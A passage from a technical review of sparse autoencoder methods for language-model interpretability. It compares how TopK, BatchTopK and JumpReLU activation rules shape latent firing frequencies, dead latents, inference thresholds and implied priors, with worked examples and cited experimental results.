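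However, TopK latents that still fire near the threshold jump from zero to roughly the value of the $k$-th largest pre-activation, whereas L1 latents rise gradually from zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the effect of these jumps in five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Setting one active latent to zero in the earlier layer changed which latents fired in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the latents that started or stopped firing made up 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but such latents made up only 5% of the squared change.

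### Directions that are useful on most tokens

The saving $a^2 - b^2$ doesn't depend on the latent's firing frequency either. A direction that is strong on 90% of tokens can have a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, and each firing loses only what the excluded latent would have contributed on that token. With $k = 50$, such a latent accounts for 1.8% of all firings, no matter how large its values are. Under an L1 penalty, large values would give it one of the largest penalties of any latent in the SAE.

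TopK also does little to stop several latents from sharing one direction, because using an extra latent carries almost no penalty when a token has slots to spare. The number of dense latents in practice depends on $k$ and has to be measured. At the extreme, an SAE could learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and use them on every token. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, moved towards such dense solutions from about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$.

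The threshold also affects how often a dense latent fires. The two densest latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs track position in the text. One fires more strongly later in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens, and the other fires more strongly earlier and is active on about 35%. Every token has a position, and the researchers thought TopK was probably cutting off the lower values. If so, the 40% depends on where the $k$-th largest pre-activation lies, and a larger $k$ should raise it.

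### The same number for simple and complex tokens

TopK gives every token $k$ slots, even though some tokens contain much less information than others. The clearest case is the marker at the start of a document. A language model that reads from left to right has no earlier context at the marker, so the activation there is the same in every document, and the same latents fire each time. In the earlier example with sequences of 1,024 tokens, a latent that fired only on this marker had a frequency of about 0.1%. With $k = 50$, TopK makes 50 latents fire at least that often if their pre-activations are positive, even if one latent would have been enough to reconstruct the marker.

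SAEs that can vary the number of active latents per token use fewer on the start marker. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found two peaks in the distribution of this number, and the start marker accounted for the lower one, at around 10 latents. Its authors thought one latent would ideally be enough for the marker. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which fixes only the average count, reports a similar low peak for the marker.

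TopK determines how many latents fire beyond those a simple token needs, but not which ones. If the same few general latents are the extra ones on most simple tokens, they move towards the dense end of the histogram. If the extra latents vary from token to token, the additional firings are spread across latents with moderate and low firing frequencies.

Evidence that complex tokens need more than $k$ latents is less direct. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suspect that their activations contain more features. They list the fixed count as a limitation and would prefer to constrain only the average L0. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts, trained a linear probe to predict the ratings from activations, and used the prediction to set $k$ for each input. In ten language models, their SAEs reconstructed activations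 better than SAEs with fixed sparsity. This supports a variable count, but the method gives complex texts more latents by design, so that allocation is not itself a finding.

One might expect rare latents to be safer when $k$ is larger, because there are more slots. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the opposite when they tested whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$. For rare latents, which they define as those with frequencies between 0.5% and 5%, the results averaged over the widths were:

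| $k$ | Rare latents still active on the paraphrase | Inputs with a near-tie at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

In a near-tie, the $k$-th and the next pre-activation differ by less than 0.01. As $k$ grows, the threshold drops into a range where many latents have similar values, so small changes in wording can alter the selection. Width made little difference, with the averages for the three widths within 1.9 percentage points of each other. The test used activations averaged over the tokens of a text, and a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase drops that word. Huang and colleagues also found that the active latents closest to the threshold dropped out 94.1% of the time, versus 0.6% for those farthest above it, so the threshold is a likely cause of much of the instability.

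These changes don't necessarily lower the firing frequencies of rare latents as a group. When one latent loses its slot, another usually gains it, and the sum of the frequencies stays the same. The histogram can therefore look stable even when many individual firings depend on near-ties.

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Like a ReLU latent below zero, a latent outside the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. If it is outside the top $k$ on every input, it can recover only if changes to other parameters bring it back.

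Gao and colleagues reported that up to 90% of latents were dead in an SAE with about two million latents, trained on GPT-2 small with $k = 32$ and no measures to prevent dead latents. Dead latents shift the rest toward higher frequencies, since the frequencies still sum to 32. With 90% dead, the remaining 10% would have a mean frequency ten times that of an SAE of the same size with every latent alive.

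Gao and colleagues prevent most of this in two ways. They start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that a latent initially detects the same direction it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss, AuxK. During training, they mark a latent as dead when it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each token, they calculate the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode these alone to get a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

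$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. At $k = 32$, the dead latents thus have 16 times as many slots in the auxiliary reconstruction as the live latents have in the main one. AuxK adds about 10% to the cost of training.

The gradient trains dead latents to represent what the live ones miss, which gives them a chance of reaching the top $k$ later. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training code holds $e$ fixed, so the auxiliary gradient changes only the dead latents and their decoder columns. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the same idea for a related architecture that spans several layers.

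AuxK also affects where the histogram's left edge falls. A latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens repeatedly counts as dead and receives auxiliary updates that push it to fire more often. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one in 10 million as, in a sense, the minimum frequency, although AuxK's small weight may let some latents fall below it. A different cut-off during training could move the edge without any change in the activations.

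Above that edge, their histogram has a single peak, and the log frequencies are roughly normally distributed. They didn't find the separate cluster of rare latents that *Towards Monosemanticity* had reported for L1 SAEs. The frequencies can still be very unequal. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, and the base-10 logarithms of its firing frequencies have a standard deviation of 1. The mean frequency is about 0.1%, but the histogram peaks at only 0.007%, and about 1% of the latents produce half of all firings.

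AuxK doesn't always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK SAEs trained with an auxiliary loss still had many latents that counted as dead when mean L0 was low, because they fired much less often than the training window required. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. *Llama Scope* managed without an auxiliary loss. It let many latents fire at first and lowered the number to $k$ over the first 10% of training, because with $k$ fixed from the start, some latents didn't fire until halfway through.

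### Changing the rule after training

An SAE trained with one value of $k$ can run with another. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error kept falling when they raised $k$ slightly above its training value, then rose substantially as they raised $k$ further. They describe this as overfitting to $k$. A likely reason is that latents outside the top $k$ for a token did not affect its reconstruction during training, so training did not make their values accurate. Firing frequencies measured at a much larger $k$ would count many of these latents as active.

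They also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold shared by all latents, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The error was the same as with TopK when the average count was below the training $k$, but higher when it was above. When Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) made the same replacement in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, at an average of 64 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, the share of variance explained by the TopK SAE fell only from 85.8% to 85.1%.

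Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold worsens reconstruction only slightly, but it can change the histogram of firing frequencies. The mean frequency stays the same if the average number of active latents per token does, but firings move from tokens with low pre-activations to tokens with high ones. *Llama Scope* adopted its fixed threshold so that a latent doesn't stay inactive merely because others are stronger. Its published frequencies therefore probably describe the SAEs with this threshold rather than with the TopK rule used in training.

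Gao and colleagues' remedy for overfitting, Multi-TopK, trains on two or more values of $k$ at once. Writing $\mathcal{L}(k)$ for the reconstruction error with $k$ active latents, they found that

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

was enough for the error to keep improving as they raised the number of active latents after training. It also made TopK and the fixed threshold nearly equivalent at every count they tried. The price was a slightly higher error at the original $k$.

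### Training at every value of k

HierarchicalTopK, the method that Balagansky and colleagues propose, extends this to every count up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2.$$

The strongest latent on a token appears in all $K$ reconstructions and the lowest-ranked active latent appears in only one, so a firing's rank matters a great deal when $K = 128$.

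In a comparison of SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, one hierarchical SAE matched or beat separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at 32, 64 and 128 active latents. But in the document search system that *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) builds on SAE latents, the hierarchical variant performed no better than plain TopK.

At $k = 128$, the hierarchical SAE's frequency histogram is skewed towards rarer firing than a standard SAE's, and more of its latents have high activation values. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the loss favours latents that can be the strongest on a token and reconstruct much of the activation alone. Latents that specific would plausibly fire on fewer tokens, but the researchers didn't test this explanation separately. A lower L0 can't explain the shift, because both SAEs have 128 active latents per token and the same mean firing frequency of 0.195%.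 They also have similar numbers of nearly dead latents. If most of the hierarchical SAE's latents fire less often, a minority must fire more often to keep the mean the same.

Lowering $k$ after training shows the effect of ranking. Balagansky and colleagues ran the SAEs trained with $k = 128$ at $k = 64$ and then $k = 32$, and counted the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. The count grew faster in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in the hierarchical one. Many latents in the first two evidently fired mainly at the lower ranks, so they almost stopped firing when $k$ was reduced.

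## BatchTopK: a fixed average with a variable count per token

TopK gives every token $k$ active latents, whether it is the marker at the start of a document or the most complicated token in the text. BatchTopK instead allows $n \times k$ firings across a training batch of $n$ tokens, so the average per token is always $k$, but some tokens can have many more active latents than others.

### Pooling the pre-activations

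Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, put all the pre-activations of a batch into one list, keep the $n \times k$ largest and set the rest to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the survivors as a set of token-latent pairs. In the notation used here,

$$\mathcal{I} = \arg\max_{|\mathcal{S}| = nk} \;\sum_{(t,i) \in \mathcal{S}} \pi_i(x_t),$$

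where $\pi_i(x_t)$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ on token $t$. A surviving latent keeps its pre-activation as its value. As with TopK, the loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term for dead latents. Kola Ayonrinde arrived at the same selection rule at about the same time and called it Mutual Choice in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*.

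A batch of four tokens with five latents and $k = 2$ is enough to compare the two rules:

| Token | a | b | c | d | e | Active under TopK | Active under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a, b | a |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | a, b | a, b, c |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a, d | none |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | a, d | a, c, d, e |
| TopK frequency | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
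| BatchTopK frequency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |

BatchTopK keeps the eight largest values in the batch, from 9 down to 4. Both rows of frequencies sum to 2, the mean L0. If the decoder columns are at right angles and each value is the true strength of its feature, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 77.25 for TopK and 6.25 for BatchTopK. Almost all of TopK's error comes from tokens 2 and 4, where it has to drop values of 6, 5 and 4 while keeping values of 1 and 2 on other tokens.

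BatchTopK spreads the firings more evenly in this batch and makes two unused latents fire, but the same rule can make firing less even in other batches. In a batch of four tokens with $k = 1$, suppose latent a has the value 5 on each of the first two tokens, and a different latent has the value 6 on each. The last two tokens each have a single active latent with the value 1, and these two latents are also different. TopK gives the four winning latents a frequency of 0.25 each. BatchTopK gives latent a a frequency of 0.5 and the two strongest latents 0.25 each, while the two weak latents never fire.

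### One threshold at inference

The batch rule makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. Removing token 2 from the first example leaves six firings for the other three tokens, and the sixth goes to latent a on token 3. Token 3 previously had no active latents, and its pre-activations haven't changed. *BatchTopK: A Simple Improvement for TopK-SAEs* (2024), an Alignment Forum post, adds that training batches mix tokens from many documents, whereas the tokens in a batch at inference are often related. A batch taken from one very simple document would still get an average of $k$ firings per token.

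They therefore replace the batch rule after training with one threshold for all latents and all tokens. They record the smallest surviving value in each of a number of batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\Big[\min\{f_i(x_t) : f_i(x_t) > 0\}\Big].$$

At inference, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is above $\theta$. The training library described in Decode Research's *Training SAEs* converts BatchTopK SAEs to this threshold rule when saving them, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes the same conversion. Firing frequencies for a published BatchTopK SAE therefore probably reflect the threshold rule rather than the batch rule used in training.

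Mean L0 at inference can differ from $k$, because averaging the batches' smallest surviving values into one threshold doesn't guarantee an average of $k$ firings per token. The smallest survivor is 4 in the full four-token batch and 2 in the batch without token 2, so $\theta = 3$. With this threshold, the first batch still has eight firings, because none of its values lie between 3 and 4. The second batch loses its firing at 2 and has five left instead of six. The total is 13 firings on seven tokens, a mean L0 of 1.86. Other values could give a mean above 2.

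This error is probably small in practice. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained with batches of 4,096 tokens, and the cut-off should vary much less between batches of that size than between tiny ones. In their tests, the threshold gave slightly better reconstructions than the batch rule, which they explain by describing the batch cut-off as a noisier version of the same threshold.

A change of text can matter more. Under a fixed threshold, a document with more strong pre-activations gets more firings, as longer documents did with the *Llama Scope* SAEs. Methods that speed up language models by zeroing small activations have a similar problem. *TopK-Guided* (2026) tested one that calibrates a threshold in advance to zero 50% of activations. On Llama-2-7B, it zeroed 48.14% on one dataset and 48.36% on another, so about 3 to 4% more activations than intended stayed active. These aren't SAE activations,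 so the size of the error may be different for SAEs.

A PyTorch implementation by Stevens stores the threshold in the SAE and has a momentum setting, which suggests that the threshold is a running average over recent batches. A running average would lag behind if the encoder were still changing quickly. If the stored threshold is still zero, the code uses a plain ReLU instead, so every positive pre-activation fires and L0 could rise far above $k$.

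The threshold can also be set directly from the target count. At a width of 12,288 and $k = 32$, it should be the value that 0.26% of all pre-activations exceed, and the 2024 post suggests estimating this quantile during training. Balagansky and colleagues chose their threshold so that the expected count equals $k$. Either approach gives the right mean L0 on text like the calibration sample, but not necessarily on other text.

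Evidence conflicts on how closely a trained SAE depends on its selection rule. The 2024 post reports poor results from using TopK on an SAE trained with BatchTopK, and vice versa. On Gemma 2 2B with 64 active latents, however, Balagansky and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE explained only 0.13 percentage points more variance with a threshold than with TopK. The experiments used different language models and code, and neither source explains the discrepancy. If the swap is as harmless as the Gemma result suggests, someone could isolate the effect of the selection rule by measuring a frequency histogram under each rule with the same trained weights.

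### One scale of size for all tokens and latents

Under TopK, each firing could instead have gone to the strongest latent left out on the same token, so it gives up that latent's squared strength. In the first example, this amount is 0 on token 3, 0.25 on token 1, 25 on token 4 and 36 on token 2. Under BatchTopK, the firing could have gone to a latent on any token in the batch. The strongest latent left out has strength 2, so the amount given up is 4 on every token. In a large batch, the strongest latent left out and the weakest one kept have nearly equal strengths, so the amount is close to $\theta^2$ on every token. BatchTopK then acts like a fixed penalty of $\theta^2$ per firing, adjusted so that the average count is $k$.

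Each firing counts equally toward BatchTopK's limit, whatever its size, so strong latents can fire on most tokens as easily as they can under TopK. An isolated latent fires when its feature's strength is above $\theta$, while under an L1 penalty it fires when the strength is above $\lambda/2$. If these two thresholds are equal, the latent fires equally often under both methods, so a strong feature still gets a higher firing frequency than an equally common weak one. Unlike an L1 penalty, BatchTopK doesn't shrink the values it keeps or penalize larger ones more.

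TopK also favours latents with large values, but a weak latent can still fire on a token where few others are stronger. With a single threshold, a latent whose values never reach $\theta$ is dead no matter how common its feature is. Selecting latents this way assumes that the largest activations probably matter most for the reconstruction, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The assumption is reasonable for reconstruction error if every decoder column has length one, because a small activation can then move the reconstruction only a small distance. It is less safe for the language model's later computation, where a small component can matter a great deal in some contexts. Latents may also have different natural scales, and learning a separate threshold for each latent avoids this difficulty.

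The length of the decoder columns matters here, as it does under an L1 penalty, but the loophole is to shorten the columns rather than lengthen them. If training left the lengths free, a latent could double its pre-activations and halve the length of its decoder column. It would then outrank more of the other latents and fire more often, even though it still represented the same feature.

BatchTopK compares pre-activations across all the tokens in a batch, so the length of each token's activation matters. Biases aside, halving an activation's length halves its pre-activations, so a token with a short activation may get few latents or none, like token 3. An activation ten times longer than the rest would leave fewer firings for the other tokens in its batch. This effect depends on preprocessing. Ayonrinde scales every activation to length one before it reaches the SAE, and the 2024 post also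 normalises its inputs. Scaling each token separately removes differences in length, leaving only differences in how each activation's length is divided among features.

The number of latents a token uses still doesn't measure its complexity. Suppose the features are at right angles, every activation has length one and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.1. An activation with a single feature of strength 1 uses one latent, and an activation with 64 features of strength 0.125 uses 64. But an activation with 400 features of strength 0.05 uses none. A low count can therefore mean that a token is simple or that its content is spread across so many features that few pass the threshold.

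### How many latents each token uses

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. The GPT-2 SAEs had from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and the Gemma SAEs had 16,384. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens in sequences of at most 128 tokens.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at each value of $k$ on both models. It also did less damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. At $k = 32$, these advantages held in most comparisons across the GPT-2 widths. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU SAEs on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, its reconstruction error was lower than JumpReLU's throughout, but it did less damage to the predictions only at $k = 16$. The 2024 post covered only GPT-2 and warned that its results came from a single sweep and might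 be a fluke. The Gemma results make that less likely, though they come from one layer and one width.

The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. A separate peak at the low end came from the marker at the start of each sequence. The authors first suspected this because the peak contained about one token in 128, and each sequence was 128 tokens long.

The marker clearly shows the variable count, but it can explain only a small part of the improvement. With $k = 32$, if BatchTopK uses one latent on the marker, it frees 31 firings for the other 127 tokens, or about 0.24 each, an increase of less than 1%. Most of the gain must come from moving firings between ordinary tokens.

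The marker has a clearer effect on the histogram. With one marker in every 128 tokens and $k = 32$, TopK normally makes 32 latents fire on at least 0.78% of tokens, three times the mean frequency at a width of 12,288. If BatchTopK activates only one latent on the marker, the other 31 may fire much less often, depending on how often they fire elsewhere.

### What the counts leave open

Bussmann and colleagues plot the number of active latents on each token but give no firing frequencies for individual latents. In the table of firings, counts are row totals and frequencies are column averages, and one doesn't determine the other. The counts under BatchTopK in the first example are 1, 3, 0 and 4. The observed frequencies are 0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the same counts also allow 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with one latent dead. A wide spread of counts therefore shows that the SAE uses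 its flexibility but gives very little information about rare or dense latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare firing frequencies in TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, but not in BatchTopK SAEs. Their comparison appeared on the same day as the first BatchTopK post.

Balagansky and colleagues later counted nearly dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The numbers were similar at $k = 128$, so pooling the batch evidently had little effect on how many latents almost never fire. BatchTopK did handle more active latents than it was trained with better than TopK did. Its reconstructions kept improving as the number of active latents rose from 128 to 512, which the researchers attribute to the number varying between tokens during training.

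The auxiliary loss may hide differences between TopK and BatchTopK in how often their rarest latents fire. In the 2024 post, a latent counts as dead after five batches (20,480 tokens) without firing, whereas Gao and colleagues typically waited for 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 20,480 tokens would therefore often count as dead in the post and receive auxiliary updates. Both the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs in the post use this cut-off, which could bring the left edges of their firing-frequency distributions closer together regardless of the selection rule.

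At the dense end, the main claim is that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very large values crowd out latents that fire often with moderate values. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues this. However, each firing takes one place regardless of its size, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 takes an average of only 0.0001 places per token. It would take 10,000 such latents to use one place per token on average. The lottery can therefore matter only through the combined effect of many rare latents.

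Oozeer and colleagues' alternative, Sampled-SAE, first scores every latent over the batch, for example by the length of its vector of pre-activations. It then applies the BatchTopK rule to only the $\ell k$ highest-scoring latents. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the share of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens was two to three times as large in the best versions as in BatchTopK. They read this as a sign that BatchTopK underuses dense latents.

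Much of the increase follows from the restriction itself. A batch still has $nk$ firings, but only $\ell k$ latents can fire, so their mean frequency within the batch is $1/\ell$. At $\ell = 5$, that is 20%, twice the cut-off for a dense latent. Overall frequencies will be lower if different latents enter the pool in different batches, but a score that favors frequent activity will tend to select many of the same ones. The higher density is therefore poor evidence that BatchTopK was suppressing useful latents.

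The other results are mixed. At $\ell = 5$, the version that scores latents by vector length left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. Each did better than the other in some tests of detecting chosen concepts with a few latents. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they found no evidence that the denser latents are more interpretable, and they studied only one layer of one model. They also built synthetic data with rare and common features at high and low strengths, which could have tested the lottery directly. On these data, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance and Sampled-SAE trained poorly, but they did not report which kinds of features either SAE recovered.

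### The implied prior over sets of latents

A selection rule can also imply a statistical assumption about which latents should be active. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions by treating SAE training as a search for the most probable latent values given the activations. The reconstruction error then serves as the negative log-likelihood, and the sparsity rule supplies the prior, which is the probability of the latent values before the activations are known.

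For $T$ tokens, TopK and BatchTopK impose the constraints

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (L0_t - k)^2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L0_t - k = 0.$$

The first forces every token to have exactly $k$ active latents. The second fixes only the average. Attaching Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices for breaking the constraints, turns them into terms of the loss. TopK needs a separate price for each token, and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch, in line with the uniform charge of about $\theta^2$ per firing. The BatchTopK prior is then

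$$P(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_T)) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda (L0_t - k)}.$$

At one step, Lubana and colleagues take the absolute value of $L0_t - k$, which would penalise each token for having more or fewer than $k$ active latents. The constraint on the average doesn't require that. The next step works with either form, because both depend only on how many latents are active.

The prior depends only on the number of active latents, so all sets of the same size are equally probable. Given the set, the active values are independent and uniform up to some maximum. The prior therefore doesn't pull them towards zero, which is consistent with the absence of shrinkage. The prior for an L1 penalty, by contrast, gives large values less probability than small ones.

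With five latents and $k = 2$, there are ten possible pairs, each with probability 1/10, so any specific sequence of pairs for four tokens has probability 1/10,000. That includes both the TopK result in the first example, where latent a fires every time, and a result that spreads the firings as evenly as possible. BatchTopK adds a distribution over the number of latents per token, but once those counts are fixed, all choices of latents are again equally likely, so neither rule encodes a preferred frequency distribution.

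A random draw from this prior would still tend to give every latent about the same frequency, because far more tables are even than lopsided. But training searches for the single table that best combines prior and fit, so when tables have equal prior probability, only the fit distinguishes them.

The derivation ignores the limits of the encoder, which has to choose latents by comparing pre-activations. The preference for large values therefore comes from the selection step and the reconstruction error, not the prior. The prior also treats tokens as independent and gives every position in a text the same distribution of counts. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of two language models take more dimensions to describe later in a text. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can use more latents there if more pre-activations pass the threshold.

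Measured frequencies are far from equal. Ayonrinde ranked the latents in public TopK SAEs from Gao and colleagues by firing frequency and found that it falls roughly in proportion to $1/(\text{rank} + 6.8)$. On that curve, the latent at rank 100 fires about 190 times as often as the one at rank 20,000. The curve fits well between those ranks and less well beyond them, where latents fire less often than it predicts. This shortfall began at about rank 3,000 at the start of training and at about rank 24,000 by the end. Training therefore raised the frequencies of thousands of latents relative to the curve, even though TopK's prior is the same for every latent.

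## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent in the SAE. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and learns all of them during training. If latent $i$ has the threshold $\theta_i > 0$, its value is

$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,H\big(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i\big),$$

where $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With a threshold of 0.4, a pre-activation of 0.39 becomes 0, and a pre-activation of 0.41 stays at 0.41. A ReLU latent that starts firing at the same point would output only 0.01.

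In a JumpReLU SAE, as in an L1 SAE, whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The firing rule is also the same during and after training, so the histogram of firing frequencies shows the effect of the rule the SAE trained with. Published TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, by contrast, often use a threshold in place of their training rule.

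Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a Gated SAE whose two paths share their encoder directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. The two methods differ only in their training losses. If they produce different firing-frequency histograms from the same activations, the difference must come from training, because either architecture can represent the other's solution.

### What one more firing costs

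The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i\big).$$

Every firing adds $\lambda$, whatever its size. Take one isolated latent with a unit decoder column and a feature of strength $a$. If the latent stays silent, the error is $a^2$. If it fires with value $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda$, which is smallest at $f = a$, where it equals $\lambda$. Firing therefore pays when

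$$a^2 > \lambda, \qquad \text{so the best threshold is } \theta = \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

Activations above the threshold keep their full size. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the latent outputs zero for strengths below 0.2 and outputs 1 for a strength of 1. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ puts the threshold in the same place, but the latent then outputs 0.8 for a strength of 1.

At matching thresholds, this isolated latent fires on exactly the same tokens under both penalties, so its firing frequency is the same too.

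The L1 and L0 penalties do treat strong, frequent latents differently. In the L1 section's example of a latent with values between 1.5 and 2.5, moving 1.5 units into the decoder bias lowers the L1 loss by about 0.6 per token. Under the L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.04$, the same move lowers the loss by only about 0.005, because the latent still fires on four tokens in five and each firing adds the same penalty as before.

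The L0 penalty also can't be lowered by rescaling, as the L1 penalty can, because rescaling a latent and its threshold together doesn't change how often the latent fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the decoder columns at length one, but later found that dropping this constraint made no difference to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

The threshold $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is the same for every isolated latent, so an SAE made entirely of isolated latents would have the same firings as a BatchTopK SAE with that threshold. Separate thresholds become useful when latents overlap, because the error a firing removes then depends on what the other latents have already reconstructed.

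### A gradient for a step function

Training adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss, and for the threshold this slope is zero. If a latent's pre-activation on a token is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.4, raising the threshold to 0.401 changes neither the latent's value nor L0. The loss stays flat until the threshold reaches 0.5, and then jumps. The encoder and decoder still get ordinary gradients from the reconstruction error, but not from the L0 penalty.

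Averaged over many tokens, the loss does have a slope. Raising the threshold slightly silences the small share of tokens whose pre-activations lie just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues differentiate the expected loss and obtain

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, I_i(x) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i \,\big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

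Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of its pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation is the average error that a firing right at the threshold removes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for that firing. The threshold rises if the error removed is less than the penalty and falls if it is greater.

For the isolated latent, the residual $x - \hat{x}$ is zero just above the threshold and has length $\theta$ just below it. $I_i$ is therefore 0 just above the threshold and $2\theta^2$ just below it. The derivation uses the midpoint, $\theta^2$, and setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$ again.

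To estimate this gradient from a batch, the method uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial derivative for the missing one when computing gradients. The SAE's output still uses the true step. With a box of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, the estimate for a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{t\,:\;|\pi_i(x_t) - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \big( I_i(x_t) - \lambda \big).$$

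Only tokens with pre-activations inside the box contribute. A narrow box contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes tokens that aren't marginal and biases them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ on activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the box with other shapes, such as a triangle or a Gaussian, made little difference.

The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so it affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles. In practice, speed matters for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 2,048, its values are spread evenly between the threshold and 0.1 above it, and its pre-activations are equally dense just below the threshold. About 39,000 of the 8 billion training tokens would then fall inside the box. If the latent instead fired on one token in 10 million, with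 the same spread of values, only about eight would.

With the optimiser settings in the same paper, one such isolated gradient changes the threshold by at most about 0.2%, so eight of them would move it by less than 2%. A very rare latent's threshold must therefore have risen mostly earlier in training, when the latent fired more often. Latents fire more often early on because all thresholds start at 0.001, which is low enough to let through most positive pre-activations.

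Training length also matters because the thresholds start low. With a learning rate of 0.00007 on the logarithm of the threshold, a fiftyfold rise takes about 56,000 steps even if every gradient points the same way. That is about 230 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096. If training stops before the thresholds have finished rising, the measured frequencies will be too high.

### A feature that is present half the time

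JumpReLU removes the conflict in the toy example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE paper, because the threshold no longer shifts the reported value. But the choice of threshold still has a large effect on the measured frequency. In the example, the feature is present on half of all tokens, and the projection onto the latent's direction follows $N(0, 1)$ when the feature is absent and $N(2, 1/4)$ when it is present, where the second number is the variance.

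The normal distribution gives the following results:

| Threshold | Measured frequency | Share of firings that are false | Share of true occurrences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 33% | almost none |
| 1 | 56.8% | 14% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 45.4% | 7% | 16% |

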